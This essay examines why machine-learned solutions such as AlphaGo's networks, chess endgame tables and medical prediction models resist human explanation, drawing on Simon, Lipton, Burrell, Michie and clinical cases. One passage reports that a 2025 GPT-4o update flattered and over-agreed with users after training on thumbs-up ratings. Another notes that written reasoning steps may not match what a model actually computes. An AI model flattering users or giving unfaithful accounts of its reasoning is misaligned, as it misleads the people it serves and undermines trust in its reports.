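# Machine-learned solutions too large for people to take apart, and what that means for explaining them

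## How AlphaGo chose its moves, and why it could not say why

A machine-learned system is a computer program that learns how to do its task from data or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such systems now solve some tasks in ways that nobody, including their builders, can follow step by step. The best-known case is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, holder of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Google later admitted that the result surprised even the program's makers. People still cite two moves from that match, one by AlphaGo and one by Lee, when they argue about whether anyone can explain what such a system does.

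*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind had five more months to train it before the match in Seoul, so the details below apply to the earlier version.

### A game too big to calculate

The rules of Go take a few minutes to learn. Two players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with roughly 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. This gives Go something like 10^360 possible sequences of moves. The number of possible positions is smaller but still too large to examine every one. The Czech technology site SMARTmania puts it at about 2.1 × 10^170, compared with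 roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Every position s has a true value, v\*(s), the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Anyone who knew v\* could play perfectly by always moving to the position with the best value. Nobody can compute it for Go, so a program has to look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Chess programs did this well for decades with handwritten scoring formulas, because the pieces left on the board give a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go all stones are worth the same, and the lead depends on which groups will survive and which will link up. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, says that no scientist managed to find good rules of thumb for Go and that the knowledge had to come from learning.

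### What the networks learned

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. AlphaGo's networks take in numbers that describe the board. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, sets any negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets these weights, which are the network's parameters, without anyone choosing them individually. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the wanted output, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then does the same with the next example, many millions of times.

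AlphaGo's first network, a policy network, takes a position s and gives a probability p(a|s) for each legal move a. Silver and colleagues initially trained it just to imitate human players, by predicting the move played in each of about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. At its best, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for earlier research groups.

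The team then copied the policy network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games in a day against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. This stage used no human examples, only the result of each game. The new network beat the original, which had learned only by imitation, in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

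The value network instead predicts who will win from a given position, expressed as a single number v(s). When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results and did poorly on new games, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. After training on these, the network's errors on training positions and new ones were nearly equal, which is usually a sign that a network has learned something general.

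### How the search puts them together

Tree search means looking ahead along branches: this move, that reply, the next move. AlphaGo's search consists of a great many short trips, called simulations, down a growing tree of possible continuations. At each position along the way the program takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

a = argmax [ Q(s, a) + u(s, a) ], where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

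Q(s, a) is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term, u, is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

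A trip ends at a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree. There the program makes two estimates. One is the value network's number. The other comes from a playout, in which a crude, very fast move-picker finishes the game from that position and the program notes the result z. The leaf's evaluation mixes them:

V(s_L) = (1 − λ) · v(s_L) + λ · z_L, with λ = 0.5

The program includes V in the average for each move on the path, then starts the next simulation. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can distort an average.

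The network trained to imitate human moves worked better in the P term than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had narrowed its choice to one. The program also played better when it combined the value network with playouts. With λ = 0.5, it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

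The full formula multiplies the bonus by a constant (5 in the Fan Hui match) and by the square root of the number of simulations so far. After 10,000 simulations from a position, a move with a 40% prior and 4,000 visits has a bonus of 0.05. A move with a 0.01% prior has the same bonus only until the search first tries it, and that single visit cuts the bonus in half. The search therefore does try unusual moves, but rarely, and it returns to one only if the first few tries give good results.

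### Moves 37 and 78

On move 37 of game two, which it won, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a thinly occupied area on the right. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go players normally play closer to the edge. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun describes a shoulder hit as a way to check an opponent's influence before it grows. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move surprised him. Another commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room, came back, and took almost fifteen minutes to reply.

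DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move. It measures how unusual the move was compared with human play, not how good it was. The search chose the move despite its low probability because the simulations that tried it had good results.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis runs DeepMind and was writing for the tenth anniversary of the match. The main developer of KataGo, a later, stronger and publicly available program, rates the move less highly in a comment on the LessWrong post *what was so great about move 37*. According to KataGo, the evaluation of the game hardly changes around move 37, Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other moves about as good. A recent KataGo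 network gives the move a prior of about 25%, so it is an ordinary candidate to a network that learned from self-play. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) adds that KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same point. The later analysis deserves more weight than the anniversary essay. Move 37 was a good move that people did not expect, and the story of the winning stone looks like one that people fitted to the game after they knew the result.

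In game four, Lee played a surprising move of his own. Behind on the board, he thought for half an hour and then, with move 78, wedged a white stone between Black's stones in the centre. This move too had a prior of one in ten thousand, so the search had hardly explored it. AlphaGo replied with a clear mistake. Its win estimate was about 70% at move 79 but collapsed at move 87, and Lee won his only game of the match. Many professionals called the wedge divine, but it may not have been sound. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from that day, a strong amateur noted that two commentators could not make it work against correct answers.

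### What the program could report

DeepMind's engineers were not in the dark about any of this. Kartik Hosanagar, in a passage from *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence* that Founding Fuel reprinted, writes that AlphaGo's own developers could not understand move 37, and that computer scientists do not know what goes on under the hood. That is too coarse. They knew every rule that the program followed, and they could read off a good deal about any single decision. For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues print the lot:

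- the value network's estimate for each possible next position
- the average result of each move, once from the value network only and once from playouts only
- the policy network's probability for each move
- the share of simulations that went to each move
- the expected continuation, meaning the line of play that the search visited most

Fan Hui did not answer one of AlphaGo's moves with the reply the program had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred that reply to his own.

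A player who asks why a move is good may want an answer that will also help in the next game, but AlphaGo's search doesn't provide one. The visit count shows where the search spent its time, which was on moves with high averages, and those averages were high because the leaves scored well. The expected continuation is easier to follow, but it stops at a position that is supposed to favour Black, and the grounds for that are again a few playouts and a number from the value network. That number comes from the network's arithmetic, where nothing corresponds to "because White's side is thin" or any other phrase a teacher could use. Shifting one stone means running the whole calculation again, and the old numbers don't show which differences matter.

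In September 2016, DeepMind published long commentaries on the match that gave reasons alongside AlphaGo's assessments. According to the American Go E-Journal, Fan Hui and two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, worked through the games to write them. The reasons came from these players, who added their analysis to the numbers AlphaGo had supplied. Good commentary alone cannot establish whether their reasons match what the networks computed.

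### A short program and a large solution

AlphaGo's method is short. The two formulas above describe most of the search, the training steps fit in a few paragraphs, and a patient reader can check all of it. The networks it produced are much larger. Based on the layer sizes that Silver and colleagues give, the policy network has about 3.9 million parameters, and the value network is about as large. Running one position through the policy network takes roughly 1.4 billion multiplications, which would take a person some 44 years at one per second without sleep. People chose and named the inputs (stone colour, the number of empty points next to a group, whether a simple chase along a diagonal succeeds), but the numbers beyond the first layer have no names.

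Judging from the KataGo developer's comment, move 37 is hard to explain because of the long-term judgement behind it, rather than the thousands of simulations in the search. The sequences that follow the move are not very complicated, and a professional can see the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be good to have over the next fifty to a hundred moves. This kind of slow, whole-board judgement leaves the least calculation to show as an explanation. By the same account, it is also where Go programs most clearly surpass people, while their weakest point is sharp tactics, where every variation needs exact proof.

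DeepMind soon stopped using human games. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play, with one network instead of two and no playouts. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

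That removed even the thin link to human habits, although professionals have since learned a good deal from such programs, and an amateur has beaten KataGo with odd tactics. The KataGo developer doubts that anyone could practically put move 37 into words, because it comes down to a feel for which positions are preferable, and thinks that today's professionals who share that feel got it mostly from practice. The LessWrong post leans toward the opposite view, that most strategies machines have found so far turned out to be understandable once someone explained them properly, and that move 37 is the nearest thing to a counterexample. Either way, nobody has yet explained the move in a way that would let a player find the next one like it. That is weak evidence that no explanation exists, and people have been looking for only ten years, so it remains open whether a solution like AlphaGo's is beyond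 explanation.

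## What it means that people cannot take a solution apart

Taking a solution apart, or decomposition, means splitting it into parts that a person can understand one at a time and then combine into an understanding of the whole. Anyone can split AlphaGo's policy network into its parameters and understand each one as a number, but nobody can combine them in their head to understand the network. People call such a system opaque when they cannot follow its workings, whether because it is too large, because its parts depend on each other, or because a company keeps it secret. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

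### Rooms and cubicles

The classic account of when decomposition works is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. It calls a system complex if its many parts interact in a way that makes the whole hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the parts and the laws they obey.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions that split each room into cubicles let a lot through. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

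Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. It is large if they are neighbours in the same room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If we write these rates in a square grid, listing the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small ε. Simon calls a system with such a grid nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only through an aggregate, here their average temperatures. His drawing has eight cubicles in three rooms, so after the first few hours three thermometers are enough, rather than eight.

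That is how people can understand some very large systems: they study one part and replace the rest with a few averages. Simon admits that very few conceivable systems have this property, and how few depends on how small ε must be. But he thinks they are common in nature, because systems that grow out of stable pieces are more likely to be finished. He illustrates this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts each, so he loses only a few minutes' work. Simon roughly estimates that if the chance of a call is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

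Training a neural network adjusts all the parameters together, a little at a time, and nothing falls apart between adjustments. The network might still end up with nearly separate parts, but Simon's watchmaker argument gives no reason to expect it. The argument may be too strong even for societies. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, calls his view significantly incomplete because it leaves out later work on complex adaptive systems. Simon himself wrote that if important systems exist that are complex but not built from subsystems within subsystems, they may to a considerable extent escape our understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have.

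### What people want from a transparent model

Simon's definition concerns how strongly parts interact and doesn't address whether anyone knows what the parts mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) starts instead with what people ask for when they want a learned model to be transparent, and finds three different requests.

One form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that this could be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one output. A decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions, can have a million end points even though each case passes through only about twenty questions. He also rejects the idea that some types of model are transparent by nature, because a compact neural network may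 be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

Another is what Lipton calls decomposability, which is narrower than decomposition as defined above. It requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying on this too much. In a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so nobody can interpret that weight without looking at the others, even though its label is clear.

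The last, algorithmic transparency, is about the training procedure. For a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. He adds that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

Later writers use the same terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the three as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has understandable parts and an understandable algorithm. That doesn't seem to follow, because people can work out a short formula by hand without knowing what its inputs stand for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as having a mathematical path from input to output that is fully open. AlphaGo would meet that definition if its parameters were available,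 since anyone could inspect every multiplication, but it doesn't meet Lipton's.

### What full disclosure leaves unsolved

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes three causes of opacity. First, a company may keep its credit-scoring formula or spam filter secret to protect it from competitors and cheats. Second, even when the code is public, most people lack the technical skill to read it. Third, there is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises a great many quantities at once, and reasoning on a human scale.

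Publishing a program removes secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill. Burrell uses two small programs, both fully open to inspection, to show that the mismatch remains even then. The first is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a figure is an 8 would point to its two closed loops. The network does not divide the task into finding loops, bars and diagonals, and pictures of what its middle units respond to don't look like parts of digits. The second is a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. Most people recognise a scam email about a fortune stuck in a foreign bank by its story, but the filter uses only the words, many of them harmless on their own. An expert can read every weight and still not find the reasons that a person would give.

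The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know everything relevant to how it works. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible ever to know all of this. Secrecy and lack of skill produce only the first kind of opacity, because someone else knows the missing facts or the person could learn them. Burrell's mismatch may produce essential opacity, at least for any human without help.

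Essential opacity doesn't rule out a good explanation. Nobody can know the path of every air molecule in a room, but we can still explain the room's temperature. Whether a person needs to know the paths depends on the question, and Humphreys's definition leaves open what counts as relevant. So a neural network is essentially opaque to all of us if every multiplication is relevant, but it may not be if only certain patterns are.

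### Four conditions that people run together

Human scale here means the amount and kind of reasoning that one trained person can follow and keep in mind at once. At least four conditions can put a solution beyond it. People treat these conditions as one because they often occur together, but a simple example of each shows that they are separate.

- Too many steps. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one after another, would take a person days. Yet every step is easy, and there is a shortcut: multiply a million by a million and one, then halve the result.
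- Parts that interact too strongly to read singly. Imagine ten switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of switches is up. The position of one switch tells us nothing about the lamp unless we also know the other nine. The rule itself fits in a sentence.
- Parts that match no human concept. A bank's formula might add just three quantities, each of them a blend of hundreds of measurements. Anyone could do the sum, but nobody could say what the three quantities are.
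- No shorter account at all. The results of twenty fair coin tosses usually follow no rule shorter than the list itself. Twenty results are easy to memorise, so this becomes a problem only when the list is long.

The remedies differ too. Long calculations become easier to follow if someone finds useful intermediate results, as mathematicians do when they divide a proof into lemmas, although some computer proofs are still too long to read. For the switches, we need a fact about the whole group, namely whether the number is odd. When the parts have no names, someone has to form a new concept and teach it. If there is no shorter account, people can only look up the answer. There are also mathematical limits on proving that a given list has no shorter account, so "no shorter account" often means only that nobody has found one.

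### Endgame tables

Chess endgame tables are a good test of these definitions because they involve no secrecy and no difficult technique. To build one, a program lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats this until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The table then gives perfect play for every position on the list.

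In *Human Window on the World*, Michie (1985) recalls a table covering four million positions of king and queen against king and rook, which Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in Toronto in 1977. The queen's side wins from nearly all ordinary positions and never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey said winning would be easy, then failed repeatedly against the computer's defence. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. After studying the ending, he succeeded on the fiftieth move of his second attempt.

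Tables have since grown much larger. The Lomonosov tables, which a team in Moscow completed in 2012, cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, and take up about 140 terabytes. Their longest forced win is a mate in 549 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record win of 243 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner does. He was giving his impression and had not tested it, but few players would disagree.

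In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe something closer to a test. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight, for which Thompson had also computed a table. The longest wins take 66 moves. The researchers later tested Roycroft and found that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved at least partial mastery.

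They then moved on to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions after allowing for symmetry. They took one of the longest solutions from the table and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters. The ten who didn't reply may also have been busy, so I would put more weight on Roycroft's result, even though it comes from one person.

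By Lipton's standards, an endgame table is highly transparent. Finding an answer takes one look-up, every entry has a plain meaning, and the procedure that builds the table is provably correct. The only obstacle is that the whole table is too large for a person to take in. But a player who has the table still does not know how to win the ending, because that requires an explanation of why the moves work that is shorter than the table itself. Such an explanation exists for king and pawn against king, and beginners learn it in an afternoon, but in 1988 nobody had one for two bishops against a queen.

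The tables also show that "no shorter account" needs a more careful definition. The rules of chess and the program that works backwards fit on a few pages, and together they reproduce every entry exactly. This is extreme compression, a description of the same behaviour in far fewer symbols. But it does not help a player during a game, because no player can run the program in their head. People lack an account that is both shorter than the table and possible for them to use.

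### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had a name for that double requirement. A program can store its answers in advance or work them out when it needs them, so it can save time by using more memory, or the reverse. Michie (1982) compares three ways of performing the same difficult classification of chess positions:

| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) | Time × memory |
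|---|---|---|---|
| Search ahead | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Decision tree made by a machine | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

People calculate slowly and cannot memorise millions of separate entries. The human window is the range of representations that stay within both limits. A large endgame table is outside it because it requires too much memory, and a deep search is outside it because it requires too much calculation.

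The decision tree in the comparison is small and fast, but it isn't necessarily readable. A learning program picks whatever questions sort its examples well, and the resulting branches may group positions in ways that no chess player recognises. Michie and the chess master Danny Kopec warned about this in a 1983 report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. They worried that operators would be unable to step in when a machine they could not follow went wrong. One of their cases was a Dutch steel mill, Hoogovens, where operators who did not fully understand the control program stood back and intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls. The case is an anecdote, and better training might have solved the problem, which would make it an example of the kind of opacity that Burrell attributes to lack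 of skill.

Michie and Hayes-Michie repeat the warning for air-traffic control and nuclear accident alarms. They want rules that both computers and people can interpret. Human experts used to supply the intermediate concepts that broke a problem into readable pieces. The 1988 report credits Stephen Muggleton's programs DUCE and CIGOL with the first full success at supplying them automatically. The project still aimed to teach such concepts to experts for chess endings where the experts had none of their own.

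### AlphaGo and a large language model

AlphaGo clearly has too many steps for a person to follow, but how strongly they interact depends on the part of the program. Its search is close to nearly decomposable, because a branch affects the choice of move mainly through its average result and number of visits, much as a room in Simon's building affects the others through its average temperature. A person can therefore read the search one branch at a time. The value network has no such averages, because the effect of one stone depends on the stones around it.

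Some of the network's unnamed intermediate numbers may correspond to things players could learn to recognise. Nobody knows whether a shorter account of the network exists. The training recipe is short, but nobody can carry it out by hand, and the same is true of the program that builds endgame tables. A second training run with different random games would also produce a different network.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and is small by today's standards. It performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each piece of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 5,500 years to finish the multiplications for a single piece. Many current models write out intermediate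 steps in ordinary language before they answer. These steps are easy to read but may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what the network computes.

Strong interaction between parts is a serious problem in language models. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, so a change made early on can affect everything after it. Simon met a mild form of this problem in economics, where he had to make an exception for consumption because it has strong links to most other sectors. In a language model, there are strong links throughout the system.

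Single units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to match to individual concepts. Researchers have had more success with combinations of units, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as a particular city or a type of programming error. People can therefore recognise some of the parts, but a list of those parts does not explain how they work together.

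Whether a shorter account exists probably depends on the ability. A model that can give the birthdays of thousands of people must store them in some form, because no rule will generate them. This is not a problem, since each birthday makes sense by itself. Linguists, by contrast, have described much of grammar in books that a student can read. Judging whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone falls somewhere between these two cases. Unlike a chess endgame table, whose entries follow from the rules of the game, a table for this task could not be filled in even with unlimited time and memory, because no rules determine which letters are right.

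## Tasks that nobody can state exactly

A task is exactly stated if someone can write down a test that determines, from the input alone, whether any answer is right. The test doesn't have to be practical to run. In Go, the rules decide who wins, so every position has a true value v\*, even though nobody can compute it. Nobody can write such a test for recognising a face, judging how ill someone is, or choosing the tone of a condolence letter.

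People who recognise a friend in a photograph know what a right answer would be and could confirm it by asking the friend, but they can't write down a rule for getting from the pixels to a name. When a hospital assesses a patient's risk, the goal is unclear too. To decide whom it can safely send home, the hospital needs to know what would happen to each patient there, but its records show only what happened after the care each patient received.

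Go players also have no written method for choosing moves. But the goal of Go is exact, so AlphaGo could play against itself and get a correct result after every game without a person judging it. When a task has no exact goal, people have to supply the right answers, and the system can only be as good as their decisions about which answers are right.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was that we can pick out a face we know from among a thousand others, but usually can't say how. He thought it was still possible to pass on such knowledge. Witnesses who can't describe a face, for instance, can help the police by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths.

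This is roughly how machine learning gets around the problem. A programmer cannot write instructions that nobody can dictate, but people who can't say how they know something can still give answers. They label thousands or millions of examples, and training then searches for a function f with a low average error:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

X is an input, such as a photograph, and Y is its label. The penalty ℓ measures how far the output f(X) is from the label, and E stands for the average over cases like those in the training data. Training uses no other description of the task, so a requirement that doesn't affect the labels, the choice of examples or the penalty has no influence on the result. Developers then test the system on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. These normally come from the same source as the training data, so the test misses the same requirements.

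### When an explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of a problem leaves out something people care about. They accept that some systems, such as postal sorting machines, do not need explaining. People can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if they have studied the problem well enough and tested the system enough in real use to trust it, as with aircraft collision avoidance.

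Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A radar operator may be unsure where a missile is, but can put a number on the doubt and calculate with it. Nobody can do that for a requirement that is not in the problem statement. Doshi-Velez and Kim give five situations in which this happens:

- Scientists want knowledge, and nobody can define fully what counts as knowledge.
- Engineers cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail.
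- A lender wants to be fair, but fairness is too abstract to encode completely.
- The system optimises a stand-in for the real goal, such as a patient's cholesterol level, and ignores whether the patient will keep taking the pills.
- Two goals conflict, such as privacy and accuracy, and nobody has settled how to trade one against the other.

The argument assumes that some goals cannot be fully stated, that good scores on the stated part are weak evidence about the rest, and that an explanation lets a person see what the scores don't measure. Few people would dispute the first assumption. How well scores predict performance on the unstated part varies from case to case. The assumption about explanations is the weakest, because it requires a faithful explanation and a reader who can recognise a bad reason. Explanations may also make people less critical. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge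 of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, cite psychological research by Koehler in which people thought a claim more likely to be true simply because someone had presented an explanation for it.

AlphaGo's objective was completely stated, yet people still want to know why move 37 was good. Doshi-Velez and Kim could fairly reply that these people have a further goal of learning. But if every wish for an explanation counts as an unstated goal, no example could count against their argument. The argument applies best to systems that people rely on to make decisions, so medical cases are a better test of it.

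### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

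The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

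The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but it dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but stored it in a single weight that anyone could change.

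Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 facts about each, and a death rate of 10.86%. Their new model adds up one graph for each fact and one for each of ten pairs of facts:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and β₀ is the starting level. A doctor can look at each graph f separately. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Probably for the same reason, it also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s study had missed.

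This case strongly supports the argument from incompleteness, because ordinary testing could not have found the fault. The model estimated the probability of death given the usual care, but the hospital needed the probability of death if it sent the patient home. Testing the model on asthma patients alone would have confirmed its low estimate, since those patients had also received intensive care. To measure the probability of death without that care directly, doctors would have had to withhold it from people who needed it.

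People still had to interpret the graphs. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Caruana and colleagues can't say whether the risk curve jumps at age 86 because doctors treat older patients less aggressively or because of an accident of the model. They inferred that the 1990s networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the simpler program had, but nobody ever looked inside the networks and found it. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the networks learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns too.

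### Cost as a stand-in for need

An American health algorithm had a similar fault, but researchers found it without any explanation of the model. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for people with the greatest health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

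In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and had about 26% more chronic illnesses at the threshold for automatic enrolment. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The team calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer to predict a mixture of cost and health instead, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients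 with the same score by 84%.

A list of the algorithm's most important inputs would probably have looked reasonable, because past bills and diagnoses are sensible inputs for predicting future bills. The fault was in choosing future bills as the label. Obermeyer's team found it because the records contained another measure of health, which they could compare with the scores. An explanation is only one way to find what a stated objective leaves out, and here it would probably have worked poorly.

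Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can write down what makes an answer helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had limited flattery. People like being agreed with, so their approval is an imperfect measure of whether an answer helped them.

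### Reading sex from the retina

A label can also be clear when nobody knows how to work it out. Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease, but they had no known way of telling from these photographs whether a patient was male or female. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure, smoking and several other facts. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both of the separate groups used for testing, which had 12,026 and 999 patients.

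Polanyi was writing about people who can do a task but can't say how. Here nobody could do the task, and the labels came from patient records rather than expert judgment, so there was no expert to ask what the networks might have picked up.

To find out, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that mattered most. Three eye doctors, who did not know what each map was meant to explain, looked at 100 maps for each kind of prediction. For sex, they agreed that the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps don't show what about these parts indicates a person's sex. They also came from a smaller, less accurate network that the team trained only to make them. The published AUC of 0.97 came from averaging ten larger networks, which may have relied on something else.

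A Japanese team then tried features that doctors can name and measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas had a more oval disc, stronger green and blue tones, and one artery closer to the centre of vision. Together, such features gave an AUC of 0.779 in young adults, well below 0.97.

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) built their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test possible explanations. One was that women's retinas have a fine mosaic pattern, because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they lack this mosaic. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so the team rejected the idea. They then covered small parts of each photograph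 with a grey square and recorded how much the network's score changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs, which led them to consider the angle between certain blood vessels.

Dieck and colleagues taught this sign to people in an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice images and 50 test images. The 210 participants averaged 54%, better than chance but far below the network, and the eye doctors among them did no better than anyone else. Dieck and colleagues conclude that the network must also use features that are still unknown and perhaps inconceivable to us. The gap shows that something is missing from the tutorial. But it is weak evidence that the missing part is inconceivable, because the quiz tested only a short lesson about a few visible signs, and people may be bad at judging small angles by eye.

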